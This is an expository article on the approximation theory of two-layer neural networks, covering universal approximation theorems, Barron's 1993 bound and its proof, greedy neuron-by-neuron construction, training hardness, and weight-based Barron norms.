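# Universal approximation by two-layer networks: Barron norms, trained features and what mean-field models can express

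## Two-layer networks and what it means to approximate a function

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, and training is the process of adjusting those numbers until the function fits some data. Approximation theory sets training aside. It concerns which functions a network can come close to under some choice of the numbers, and how large the network has to be. Mathematicians have studied the question longest for the two-layer network, which takes an input x with d coordinates and computes

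f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Each term is one hidden neuron. The weights wᵢ and the bias bᵢ turn the input into a single number, the activation function σ transforms that number nonlinearly, and the output weight aᵢ scales the result. The function σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) is the neuron's feature. The m neurons make up the feature layer, the output weights make up the readout, and m is the width. The network is called two-layer because it has two layers of weights. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) counts hidden layers instead and calls the same object a 1-layer network. Some papers put a factor 1/m in front of the sum, which makes the network an average over its neurons, and mean-field models start from this form. *Representation Formulas and Pointwise Properties for Barron Functions* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2021) notes that both forms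 lead to the same spaces of functions.

Without σ, the hidden layer would add nothing, since a weighted sum of linear functions is itself linear. Three activations recur in the theory. The step function is 0 for negative z and 1 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and mathematicians call any function with those two limits sigmoidal. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(z, 0). A sigmoid applied to a large multiple of z is nearly a step, and ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so two ReLU neurons can act as one sigmoidal neuron. Many results therefore carry over from one activation to another with small changes.

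The graph of a ReLU network with one input and m neurons is a broken line with at most m bends. Each neuron adds a bend at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by a|w|. For example, a neuron with w = 1 and b = −2 adds nothing to the left of x = 2 and a straight line of slope a to the right of it. The graph of ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) is a triangle that rises from zero at x = −1 to height 1 at x = 0 and returns to zero at x = 1, with flat lines at zero on both sides.

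With several inputs, the bend lies along the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, which is a line when d = 2. The feature is constant in every direction perpendicular to w, so its graph for d = 2 looks like a sheet of paper with one straight fold. A bump confined to a small region is awkward to build from such features because each one extends across the whole input space.

### Two ways to measure the error

The worst-case error between a network f and a target g is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over the region of interest. The mean-square error is the average of (f(x) − g(x))² when x is drawn from a probability distribution, usually that of the data. A worst-case error of ε implies a mean-square error of at most ε² under every distribution on that region. However, the worst-case error can be arbitrarily large even when the mean-square error is small.

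Two ReLU neurons can approximate a function on [0, 1] that jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint by replacing the jump with a ramp of width 0.01. For uniformly distributed inputs, the mean-square error is 0.01/12, or about 0.0008, and a steeper ramp can make it arbitrarily small. The worst-case error is 1/2 however steep the ramp is, and no continuous function can make it smaller.

The right measure of error depends on how the network will be used. Mean-square error is closer to what a statistician wants, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, explains, but a network with a small mean-square error may behave poorly where data almost never fall, which matters only if the inputs change. The same issue arises in classification, where a continuous network has to misclassify some points near a boundary between classes. In *Approximation by Superpositions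 of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) showed that the total volume of these points can be made arbitrarily small, though this alone does not control where they lie. For a single closed region, he also showed that the mistakes can be confined to a thin shell around it.

The classical universality theorem concerns worst-case error, while Barron's 1993 theorem, which gives a modest neuron count for certain functions, concerns mean squared error, so the neuron counts for the two are not quite comparable.

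### The universal approximation theorem

Cybenko proved that two-layer networks with any continuous sigmoidal activation are universal on the unit cube, meaning that for every continuous target and every ε > 0, some network of finite width has worst-case error below ε. Funahashi, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, proved similar results in the same year by other methods. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, then showed that the activation need not be sigmoidal. Any continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation can make the worst-case error arbitrarily small, and for average errors such as the mean square, the activation only has to be bounded and nonconstant.

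Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved, in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, that among locally bounded and piecewise continuous activations, universality holds exactly when σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because if σ has degree k, every feature is a polynomial of degree at most k, and adding more neurons never raises the degree. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the universality result covers every activation of practical relevance, including ReLU and the sigmoid.

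The theorem requires a bias term and a closed, bounded region, two conditions that are easy to overlook. Leshno and colleagues illustrate the need for a bias with σ = sin. Without a bias, every feature sin(wx) is an odd function, so every sum of them is odd and cannot approximate the even function cos(x) on [−1, 1]. The region must be bounded because a finite ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line in every direction, so it cannot approximate x² on the whole real line.

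Cybenko's proof works by contradiction and uses an idea from geometry. If some vectors in three-dimensional space span only a plane, there is a nonzero vector perpendicular to all of them. For continuous functions on the cube, the counterpart of that perpendicular vector is a signed measure, which spreads positive and negative mass over the cube. Suppose the networks could not approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well. Then, by the Hahn–Banach and Riesz theorems, there is a nonzero signed measure ν against which every feature σ(w·x + b) integrates to zero.

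It remains to show that no such ν exists. As we multiply w and b by ever larger numbers, the feature sharpens into a step that is 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other, while its integral against ν stays zero. Hence ν gives total mass zero to every half-space (points exactly on the hyperplane need a little extra care). A slab is the difference of two parallel half-spaces, so slabs have mass zero too. By stacking thin slabs at suitable heights, we can build staircases that approximate cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) as closely as we like, so these waves also integrate to zero against ν for every w. Their integrals are the Fourier transform of ν, and only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that vanishes everywhere, which contradicts the choice of ν.

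The theorem is correct, but the proof in the original paper had a mistake in the step from half-spaces to ν = 0. In a 1992 correction published under the same title, Cybenko credits Raymond Melton with finding the error and supplying a valid proof.

This kind of proof doesn't construct a network. Leshno and colleagues give a more constructive argument. If σ is smooth and there is one input x, the quotient [σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h is a network with two neurons. As h shrinks, the quotient tends to x times the derivative of σ at wx + b, but the output weights ±1/h grow without bound. Repeating the step k times and setting w = 0 gives xᵏ times the k-th derivative of σ at b. If σ is not a polynomial, then for each k some b makes that derivative nonzero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, and so every polynomial, arbitrarily closely. By Weierstrass's theorem, they can then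 do the same for every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. Sums of such one-dimensional functions along different directions extend the result to d inputs, and a preliminary smoothing step extends it to activations with corners or jumps.

Consider what this does for x². Three neurons suffice:

[σ(hx + b) − 2σ(b) + σ(−hx + b)] / (h²σ″(b)).

With h = 0.01, the output weights are 10,000, −20,000 and 10,000, each divided by σ″(b). Shrinking h reduces the error but increases the weights, while the width stays at three. The output is then a small difference between very large terms. E and Wojtowytsch consider this a problem for learning because a network that depends on such cancellation can match the target at the training points and be far off elsewhere.

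Leshno and colleagues remark that one can design a continuous activation for which a single neuron, cσ(wx + b), can approximate any continuous function on any interval arbitrarily well. The digits of c, w and b must then encode all the information about the target. Width is therefore a poor measure of a network's size unless one also restricts the activation and limits the size of the weights.

### Counting neurons

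Cybenko proved universality without limiting the number of neurons or the size of the weights. At the end of his paper, he wrote that he suspected most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

Ten step neurons are enough to approximate any target function on [0, 1] with slope at most 1 to within a worst-case error of 0.1. We cut the interval into ten equal pieces and put one neuron at the start of each. The first output weight is the target's value at 0, and each later weight is the change in the target since the previous cut. At any x, the network then equals the target's value at the last cut, and the target can have changed by at most 0.1 since then. In general, about 1/ε neurons are enough for a worst-case error of ε. *Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) gives a similar construction for ReLU, combining triangles into a piecewise linear function, and also gets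 an error of order 1/m with m neurons.

In d dimensions, the analogous construction divides the unit cube into ε^(−d) small cubes of side ε. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 cubes when d = 2 and 10²⁰ when d = 20. Each neuron has 22 parameters when d = 20, so the network would have about 2 × 10²¹ parameters. Halving the error would multiply that number by about a million. This exponential growth in d is called the curse of dimensionality.

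The cell count slightly understates how many features a two-layer network needs, because its features are not confined to individual cells. Mukherjee and Talukdar use a second hidden layer for the grid construction. With one hidden layer and cosine features, one can write a bump as a product of cosines, one for each coordinate, and expand the product into cosines of w·x. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that this expansion runs over 2ᵈ combinations of signs. E and Wojtowytsch nonetheless give ε^(−d) as the general scaling for two-layer networks.

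No construction can avoid the exponential growth for all targets of bounded slope. Suppose we divide the 20-dimensional cube into 5²⁰ (about 10¹⁴) cells of side 0.2 and place in each a bump of height 0.1 that points either up or down. Every pattern of ups and downs is such a target, with slope at most 1 (measured by the largest change in any coordinate). Two different patterns differ by 0.2 at the centre of at least one cell, so no single function is within less than 0.1 of both. Any method that approximates every pattern to within less than 0.1 must therefore store one binary choice per cell, whether it uses neurons, polynomials or a lookup table.

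The usual remedy in applied mathematics is to assume more smoothness. For functions with s square-integrable derivatives, Wu quotes a best possible error of order m^(−s/d) for any method with m parameters, so reaching error ε takes about ε^(−d/s) parameters. Constants aside, assuming two derivatives at d = 20 reduces the number of parameters from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰. The exponential dependence on d disappears only when s grows along with d, which is a strong assumption for a function of many variables. Continuity alone gives no rate. A continuous function can oscillate arbitrarily often, while a ReLU network of width m on a line has at most m + 1 straight pieces, so no fixed width achieves a given accuracy for every continuous target.

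Polynomials and splines are also universal, as Wu observes, so universality cannot explain why networks do better than these older methods on problems with many inputs. An explanation has to identify a class of targets that networks can approximate with few neurons. Barron's theorem describes one such class, for which the number of neurons grows like ε^(−2) instead of ε^(−d).

### Existence, size and learnability

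The statement "a network can approximate this function" can mean three things. It can mean that a good network exists at some finite width, which the universal approximation theorem guarantees for continuous targets on a closed, bounded region. It can mean that a network of practical width and moderate weights is enough, which depends on the target. Or it can mean that a training algorithm finds such a network in reasonable time from a limited number of examples.

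A standard piece of bookkeeping keeps the last claim apart from the others. Write R(f) for the average loss of f on new data, f* for the ideal predictor and f̂ for the network that training returns. Then

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − inf R(f)] + [inf R(f) − R(f*)],

where the infimum runs over all networks of the chosen size. The second bracket is the approximation error, and existence and size both concern it alone. The first bracket contains everything that can go wrong in training, including a search that stalls at poor weights and a network that fits its n examples but predicts badly on new ones.

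The first bracket can be large even when the second is zero. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU neuron on a given data set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently on every data set unless P = NP. With two ReLU neurons, the problem remains NP-hard even when some choice of weights fits the data perfectly.

Those proofs use inputs of growing dimension, but *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that training two-layer ReLU networks is hard even with two-dimensional inputs. These results concern worst-case data, and training may be much easier on ordinary data. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) lists the usual ways to avoid the hardness, which are to assume something about the data distribution, restrict the weights, or let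 the learner return a function that is not a network of the prescribed form.

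## Barron's 1993 theorem and its proof

Functions that vary independently in exponentially many small cells need exponentially many neurons, so a class of functions that small networks can approximate has to exclude them. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, excluded them by limiting how much a function oscillates. He proved that for every function in his class, the mean squared error of the best network of width m falls at least as fast as 1/m, whatever the number of inputs. From here on, f is the target and fₘ is a network of width m.

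### The Fourier moment

The Fourier transform writes a function as a sum of waves,

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω,

where the vector ω gives the direction of a wave and its length |ω| gives the frequency. The complex number f̂(ω) gives the strength of the wave through its size |f̂(ω)| and the phase, or starting position, through its angle θ(ω).

Barron's measure of oscillation is the Fourier moment

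C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

which adds up the strengths of the waves after multiplying each by its frequency. A single wave a·cos(ω·x) has C_f = |a||ω|. The function cos(3x₁) + 0.5cos(10x₂) therefore has C_f = 3 + 5 = 8, and the weaker wave contributes more because it is faster. (For separate waves like these, a sum replaces the integral.)

Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by iω, so C_f is also the total strength of the waves that make up the gradient of f. The slope of f therefore never exceeds C_f, and a function with finite C_f has a continuous gradient. A function with bounded slope can still have infinite C_f. If we change the units of the inputs so that all coordinates become ten times larger, the radius r of the region becomes ten times larger and C_f ten times smaller. The theorem uses only the product rC_f, which does not depend on the units.

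The online *Deep learning theory lecture notes* put one factor of 2π in the exponent and another in front of the integral, which gives the same number, and call that number the Barron norm. Other authors reserve that name for a norm defined by the network's weights.

The wave representation only has to hold on the region where we want to approximate f. Outside it, we can extend f however we like, and each extension gives its own C_f and a valid bound. This lets the theorem cover linear functions, which have no ordinary Fourier transform because they grow at infinity. On a ball of radius r, suitable extensions of a·x bring rC_f as close as we like to r|a|. Barron left open how to find the best extension in general.

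### The theorem

Let f have a finite C_f, let σ be any sigmoidal activation, and let μ be any probability distribution on the ball |x| ≤ r. Then for every width m there is a network

fₘ(x) = f(0) + a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

with mean squared error under μ of at most

(2rC_f)²/m

and with output weights that satisfy |a₁| + … + |aₘ| ≤ 2rC_f.

Montanari (2018), in *One lecture on two-layer neural networks*, restates the bound as a sufficient width of (2rC_f/ε)² for a root-mean-square error of ε. With r = 1, C_f = 5 and ε = 0.1, this width is 10,000 neurons, whether there are 5 inputs or 500. Halving ε multiplies the width by 4, but multiplies the number of cells in a d-dimensional grid by 2ᵈ. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the rate as Monte Carlo-like, after the method of estimating an average from random samples, and the proof shows that the comparison is exact.

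The same bound holds for every μ, but the network may depend on μ. If μ puts equal weight on n training inputs, for example, the theorem guarantees a small error only on those inputs. Integrating the squared error over volume, instead of averaging it under μ, would multiply the bound by the volume of the region, 2ᵈ for a cube of side 2. Barron and Joseph Yukich separately extended the analysis to worst-case error.

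### Waves, steps and sigmoids

The proof first shows that f(x) − f(0) is an average of single neurons, each with an output weight of ±2rC_f. It then replaces this average over infinitely many neurons with an average over m of them.

Since f is real, only the real part of the wave representation matters, and that part consists of cosines. Subtracting the value at x = 0 gives

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |f̂(ω)| dω.

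To turn this integral into an average, Barron multiplies and divides by |ω|/C_f. The function |ω||f̂(ω)|/C_f is nonnegative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability density for ω. If we draw ω from this density, then f(x) − f(0) is the expected value of

g_ω(x) = (C_f/|ω|) [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)].

High frequencies are now drawn more often, and their waves have correspondingly smaller amplitudes. The slope of the cosine is at most 1 in size, so the bracket is at most |ω·x| in size, and |g_ω(x)| ≤ C_f|x| ≤ rC_f. Subtracting f(0) makes this bound possible at low frequencies, where the factor 1/|ω| would otherwise make |g_ω(x)| arbitrarily large.

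One could stop here and approximate f by m cosines with adjustable frequencies. The survey *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) credits Emmanuel Candès's dissertation with the observation that sums of m complex exponentials reach the same rate as neural networks on Barron's class. Barron did not find this surprising, since he had defined the class by Fourier transforms, and he explained that he studied sigmoids because they were in common use. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage for choosing features to suit the target, but not for sigmoids over cosines. Barron also proved that no features fixed in advance can match the rate across the whole class.

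The next step builds each wave from step functions. The function g_ω varies only along the direction of ω, so it is really a function h(z) of the single number z = ω·x/|ω|, which lies between −r and r. We have h(0) = 0, and the slope of h is at most C_f. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, for z ≥ 0,

h(z) = ∫₀ʳ step(z − t) h′(t) dt,

because the step equals 1 exactly for those t that z has already passed. A second integral with steps that face the other way covers negative z. The wave is now a combination of steps, and the step at position t has weight h′(t) dt. All the weights together add up to at most C_f times the length of the interval, which is 2rC_f. If the total is smaller, we can top it up with pairs of steps that cancel. Barron's own proof uses finer and finer staircases to the same effect, while the lecture notes use the integral, which is exact.

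Together, the two stages show that f(x) − f(0) is an average of steps, each multiplied by 2rC_f or −2rC_f. It therefore lies in the closed convex hull of these scaled steps, the set of all functions that their weighted averages can approach. *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary* (2020) identifies this as the main insight of Barron's paper.

Finally, σ(k(z − t)) tends to the step at t as k grows, except possibly at z = t. This exception matters only if μ puts positive probability on the hyperplane where the step jumps. For each direction, this happens for only countably many t, so we can avoid them all. For any other t, the sigmoid differs noticeably from the step only in a thin layer around the hyperplane. As k grows, this layer gets thinner and adds less to the mean squared error.

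The price is that the input weights may have to be very large. Barron calculated how large for the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with inputs scaled so that z runs from −1 to 1. If no input weight exceeds τ, the bound on the root-mean-square error grows from 2rC_f/√m to

2rC_f [1/√m + (1 + 2 ln τ)/τ].

Taking τ = √m ln m roughly preserves the rate. For m = 10,000, τ is about 920, and the bracket grows from 0.010 to about 0.026. So the theorem uses steep neurons, but unlike the three-neuron approximation of x², it does not depend on weights that go to infinity at a fixed width.

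The activation can also be tanh after rescaling, or ReLU with at most twice as many neurons, according to *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017). The number doubles because two ReLU neurons are used as one sigmoidal neuron, and a steeper sigmoid requires larger weights.

### Drawing neurons at random

Barron then replaces the infinite average with a finite one by drawing m neurons independently from the distribution constructed above and averaging them. He attributes this argument to Bernard Maurey, whose unpublished result Gilles Pisier wrote up around 1980.

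Write F(x) = f(x) − f(0), and write V for the random function ±2rC_f σ(w·x + b), whose expected value is F. Let ‖h‖² stand for the average of h(x)² under μ. For independent draws V₁, …, Vₘ,

E‖F − (V₁ + … + Vₘ)/m‖² = (1/m²) [Σᵢ E‖Vᵢ − F‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E⟨Vᵢ − F, Vⱼ − F⟩],

where ⟨g, h⟩ is the average of g(x)h(x) under μ. Different draws are independent and each deviation Vᵢ − F averages to zero, so every term in the second sum vanishes. The first sum has m equal terms, which leaves

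(1/m) E‖V − F‖² = (1/m)(E‖V‖² − ‖F‖²) ≤ (2rC_f)²/m,

since V never exceeds 2rC_f in size when σ lies between 0 and 1. The term ‖F‖² that we dropped at the end leaves room for the small error made in replacing steps by sigmoids. Each neuron has an output weight of ±2rC_f/m, so the sizes of the output weights add up to 2rC_f, as the theorem requires.

The same calculation explains why a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The error of an average depends on the number of draws and how spread out they are. The space of possible neurons has d + 1 dimensions, but d enters the calculation only through the size of V. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* presents the lemma as an approximate version of Carathéodory's theorem. In the exact theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in k-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most k + 1 points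 of the set. In the approximate version, m points give a squared error of order 1/m, and k can be infinite.

When the input dimension d is small, random sampling uses more neurons than necessary. Barron points out that for d = 1, evenly spaced steps achieve a mean squared error of at most (rC_f/m)². With 100 neurons, this bound is 400 times smaller than his general one. Evenly spaced points lose this advantage as d grows. Later work improved the exponent of m for every d.

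The theorem follows from the last inequality because a random quantity cannot always exceed its average. If the expected squared error over all draws is at most (2rC_f)²/m, then at least one draw gives a network whose squared error is within this bound. The proof shows that such a network exists but does not identify one.

The proof is hard to turn into an algorithm because it draws the weights from a distribution that depends on |f̂(ω)| and θ(ω) at every frequency. Someone who knew all of these would already know f. A learner has only n examples of f, and when f has many inputs, these leave its Fourier transform largely undetermined. Anyone able to draw from the right distribution would succeed after a few attempts, since by Markov's inequality at least half of all draws have an error of at most twice the average. The theorem does not cover drawing the weights from a standard distribution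 such as a Gaussian, which amounts to choosing the features before seeing the target.

### Adding one neuron at a time

The greedy construction is closer to an algorithm. Jones (1992), in *A Simple Lemma on Greedy Approximation in Hilbert Space and Convergence Rates*, proved that adding m neurons one at a time, without readjusting the features of earlier ones, can give a root-mean-square error of order 1/√m. Barron refined the constant to match the one from the random argument and showed that the lemma applies to his class.

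Starting from a network Fₘ₋₁ that approximates F, the method forms

Fₘ = (1 − λ)Fₘ₋₁ + λg,

where g is a single neuron with output weight at most 2rC_f in size and λ lies between 0 and 1. It chooses λ and g to make the new error as small as possible. The old neurons keep their input weights and biases, and their output weights all shrink by the factor 1 − λ.

To see how much a step gains, write e for the squared error of Fₘ₋₁ and B for (2rC_f)². If we drew g at random from the distribution in Barron's proof, its deviation from F would average to zero, so the cross term would vanish again and the expected new error would be at most

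(1 − λ)²e + λ²B.

The best g does at least as well as this average. Setting λ = e/(e + B) makes the expression equal to eB/(e + B), whose reciprocal is 1/e + 1/B, so each new neuron raises 1/e by at least 1/B. After m neurons, 1/e is at least m/B, so the error is at most B/m, which is Barron's bound.

Barron showed that the search does not have to be exact. At step m, it's enough to come within a margin of order 1/m² of the best possible error. One can also pick the neuron most strongly aligned with the remaining error, meaning the one with the largest inner product ⟨F − Fₘ₋₁, g⟩, and then fit the output weights by least squares. This rule weakens the bound by a factor of 4.

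For a network with 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the greedy method replaces one search over about a million parameters with 10,000 searches over about a hundred parameters each. Each smaller search is still hard because, as Barron warned, the error as a function of one neuron's weights can have many local minima.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) made the difficulty precise for step neurons. Suppose there are n data points, each with a residual equal to the target minus the current network's output. The inner product of a step neuron with the residuals is proportional to the sum of the residuals on one side of the neuron's hyperplane. To maximise it, the hyperplane must put the positive residuals on that side and the negative ones on the other, as far as possible. This is equivalent to finding the linear classifier with the smallest total weight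 of mistakes, where each mistake is weighted by the size of its residual.

This problem is NP-hard, and it is hard even to find a neuron within a constant factor of the best. Bach derives this from Guruswami and Raghavendra's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some hyperplane classifies almost perfectly from data on which every hyperplane does barely better than chance.

In *Randomized Greedy Algorithms for Neural Network Optimization*, Xu and Xu (2024) prove that a greedy method that refits all the output weights after each addition keeps its rate if each new neuron achieves at least a fixed fraction γ of the largest possible inner product. The bound on the root-mean-square error grows only by a factor of 1/γ. Bach's argument shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee such a fraction for step neurons unless P = NP. However, his argument concerns the worst arrangement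 of points and residuals, and the residuals that arise while fitting a well-behaved target may be easier.

To avoid the search, Xu and Xu drew a fresh batch of random candidate neurons at each step and kept the best. For ReLU neurons, the batch size their theorem requires grows like m^((d+3)/2). With d = 10 and m = 100, that is 10¹³ candidates per step, ignoring constants. In their experiments, far fewer were enough. For a product of three sines in three dimensions, 64 random candidates per step gave better accuracy than a fixed grid of 16,384, and for a Gaussian bump in ten dimensions, about 500 per step achieved the best possible rate.

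The ten-dimensional bump was easy to approximate, however. It is exp(−0.703|x − c|²), where c is the centre of the unit cube, so its values on the cube lie between about 0.17 and 1, and its C_f is below 4. The experiment shows that the theoretical batch size can be much larger than needed, but a target with many fine details in unknown directions would be a harder test.

In 1993, Barron wrote that nobody knew whether an algorithm could provably produce accurate estimates for his class in time polynomial in d. He wrote that he had avoided the curse of dimensionality in accuracy, "but not in terms of computational complexity". Bach looked for a relaxation of the greedy step that would settle the question, but found only methods that need exponentially many samples to run in polynomial time, and left it open.

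Barron returned to the problem of finding the best next neuron three decades later. *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024) describes a procedure called Greedy Bayes, which replaces the search with a random draw from a probability distribution over the neuron's weights, and gives conditions under which the draw is provably efficient. *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (2024) instead draws the weights of all neurons jointly. That paper leaves practical details such as the sampler's step size and number of iterations to further work.

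### The Gaussian and the size of the constant

The Fourier transform of the Gaussian f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2) is the density of a standard normal vector ω in d dimensions, so C_f is the average of |ω|. Since the average of |ω|² is d, C_f is at most √d. For d = 100, this bound is 10 and C_f is about 9.97.

On the ball of radius r = 1 with d = 100, the theorem bounds the mean squared error by (2 × 1 × 10)²/m = 400/m. A small error therefore takes far fewer neurons than the 10¹⁰⁰ cells of a grid, but f is also very easy to approximate on this ball, because it falls only from 1 at the centre to e^(−1/2), or about 0.607, at the surface. The constant 0.803 is within 0.197 of f everywhere on the ball, so its mean squared error is below 0.039 under every distribution there. The theorem guarantees a smaller error only for networks with more than about 10,300 neurons.

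For some distributions the comparison is much worse. If μ is uniform on the ball, nearly all of its mass lies close to the surface, where f hardly varies. The best constant then has a mean squared error of about 0.000035, and 400/m is larger than this until the width exceeds 11 million.

In a note added in proof, Barron reduced the constant in the bound by a factor of 4. Replacing σ by σ − 1/2 changes only the network's constant term, but each neuron then takes values between −1/2 and 1/2, which halves the bound on its absolute value. The error bound becomes (rC_f)²/m, which is 100/m here, and falls below the error of the best constant function at about 2,600 neurons.

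The Gaussian itself needs far fewer features than these figures from the bound suggest. If we draw ω from the standard normal distribution, cos(ω·x) has expected value exactly f(x) and variance (1 − e^(−|x|²))²/2, which is at most 0.2 on the unit ball. An average of m random cosines therefore has an expected squared error of at most 0.2/m, and six are enough to beat the constant function 0.803. Barron's proof allows for the largest value a wave could take anywhere on the ball, which occurs only when x points along ω. It doesn't use the fact that in 100 dimensions most frequency vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given x.

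The unit ball is also small for this function, since a typical standard normal vector in 100 dimensions has length 10. On the ball of radius 10, f falls from 1 to practically zero, and the original bound is 40,000/m. The best constant can now have a squared error of up to 0.25, and the bound is lower than that only with more than 160,000 neurons. For general d and r = √d, the bound is 4d²/m, so the width that guarantees a given accuracy grows as d². This is fast, but much slower than exponential growth.

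C_f depends on the typical frequency and need not depend on the number of inputs. Barron gives an example in which the input is a signal x(t) on the interval [0, 1], so d is infinite. The target is an analogue of the Gaussian whose random frequency has mean squared length 1, rather than d as for the ordinary Gaussian. Then C_f is at most 1, and the original bound on the unit ball is 4/m. Dividing the exponent of the ordinary Gaussian by d also keeps C_f at most 1, but it makes the function flatter.

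In other cases, C_f grows exponentially with d. The exponent in 1/m does not depend on d for any function in the class, but the factor in front of it can depend on d in any way. If C_f doubled with every ten extra inputs, going from 10 inputs to 200 would multiply the width sufficient for the same accuracy by 2³⁸, or nearly 300 billion.

Barron warned in the same paper that C_f is an integral over d dimensions, so it's not surprising if it is often exponentially large. Having enough bounded derivatives makes C_f finite, but not necessarily moderate. As evidence that the class is useful in practice, he listed functions for which C_f grows only like √d or d, and gave rules for combining them. Montanari similarly cautions, when stating the theorem, that the width it gives is exponential in d for some interesting functions.

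A large C_f does not prove that a function needs a wide network, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the approximation error. For example, a network of width 1 exactly represents a single ReLU neuron whose bend crosses the ball. But the neuron's gradient jumps at the bend, and a function with finite C_f has a continuous gradient, so the neuron's C_f is infinite however it is extended beyond the ball. Barron called his class a first step towards identifying the functions that networks approximate well and expected that other classes might describe them better.

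## Barron norms defined by the network's own weights

A single ReLU neuron has infinite C_f, so C_f is a poor measure of how large a ReLU network must be to represent a function. Mathematicians have since defined norms using the network's own weights. These norms are finite for every finite network and determine which functions very wide networks can approximate without large weights.

### Two functions for which C_f is misleading

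The triangular bump max(1 − |x|, 0) is the three-neuron network σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1), where σ now stands for ReLU. If the size of a neuron is |a|(|w| + |b|), each of the three has size 2 and the total is 6. The Fourier transform of the bump is (1 − cos ω)/(πω²). Its product with |ω| falls only like 1/|ω|, so the integral diverges and C_f is infinite. C_f is also infinite for every other extension if the region contains one of the corners in its interior.

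The integral diverges slowly, however. Frequencies up to 1,000 contribute about 4.8 and frequencies up to a million about 9.2, so rounding off the corners very slightly gives a function with a moderate C_f. E and Wojtowytsch use the bump as an example and argue more generally that C_f should not be expected to be sharp, because it does not depend on the activation or the distribution of the inputs.

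The second function is the majority function of d bits, with d odd, which is 1 if more than half of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A single step neuron computes it, with every input weight 1 and a bias of −d/2. On the corners of the cube, any function is a sum of 2ᵈ waves whose frequencies have coordinates 0 or π. Barron cites a result of Siu and Bruck that, for majority, the total of the coefficients' absolute values grows faster than any polynomial in d. For d = 101, they add up to about 10¹⁴.

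This huge number comes from one way of extending majority beyond the corners, but another extension has a small C_f. Let g(z) rise from 0 at z = −1/2 to 1 at z = 1/2, and let its derivative be a triangular bump of height 2. Then g(x₁ + … + x_d − d/2) agrees with majority at every corner. The Fourier transform of a triangular bump is never negative, so the amplitudes of its waves add up to its height. This gives C_f = 2√d, or about 20 for d = 101.

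Even with this extension, the theorem gives a weak bound. The corners lie √d/2 from the cube's centre, so rC_f = d, and the sharper form of Barron's bound is d²/m, or about 10,200/m. A single neuron has no error, yet the bound falls below the error of the constant function 1/2 only when m exceeds 40,000.

### The smallest average weight

E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, start from a network written as an average over its neurons. They allow any probability distribution π over the triples (a, w, b):

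f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x + b) dπ(a, w, b).

A network of width m is the case in which π puts probability 1/m on each neuron. The Barron norm of f is

‖f‖ = inf ∫ |a|(|w| + |b|) dπ(a, w, b),

where the infimum, or greatest lower bound, runs over all distributions π that represent f on the region of interest. Barron space consists of the functions for which this norm is finite. E and colleagues take the region to be the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and let |w| be the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of w. A neuron's output on the cube then never exceeds its size. On the unit ball, the Euclidean length of w has the same effect.

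For a finite network, the integral becomes the path norm,

(1/m) [|a₁|(|w₁| + |b₁|) + … + |aₘ|(|wₘ| + |bₘ|)],

without the factor 1/m if the network is a plain sum. The path norm is easy to compute, but it belongs to a particular network, and many networks compute the same function. The Barron norm belongs to the function, which is why its definition needs an infimum.

On [−1, 1], for example, the triangular bump also equals σ(1) − σ(x) − σ(−x), where the first neuron has w = 0 and b = 1. This network has total size 3 instead of 6, and 3 is the minimum. The quantity 3f(0) − f(−1) − f(1) lies between −1 and 1 when f is a single neuron σ(wx + b) with |w| + |b| = 1, so for a network it is at most the total size. For the bump it equals 3.

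On the whole line, the bump's Barron norm is 6, because the network must also match the flat parts on either side. A corner at position t where the slope changes by s requires neurons of total size at least |s|(1 + |t|), which is 2 for each of the bump's three corners. A function's norm therefore depends on the region where the network has to match it.

E and Wojtowytsch list other ways different distributions can give the same function. Two neurons with the same w and b and opposite output weights cancel. A common random initialisation makes the output weights a and −a equally likely, so an infinitely wide network starts as the zero function even though its neurons have positive average size. On the unit disk, x₁² + x₂² can be represented with neurons pointing only along the coordinate axes, only along any rotated pair of axes, or evenly in all directions.

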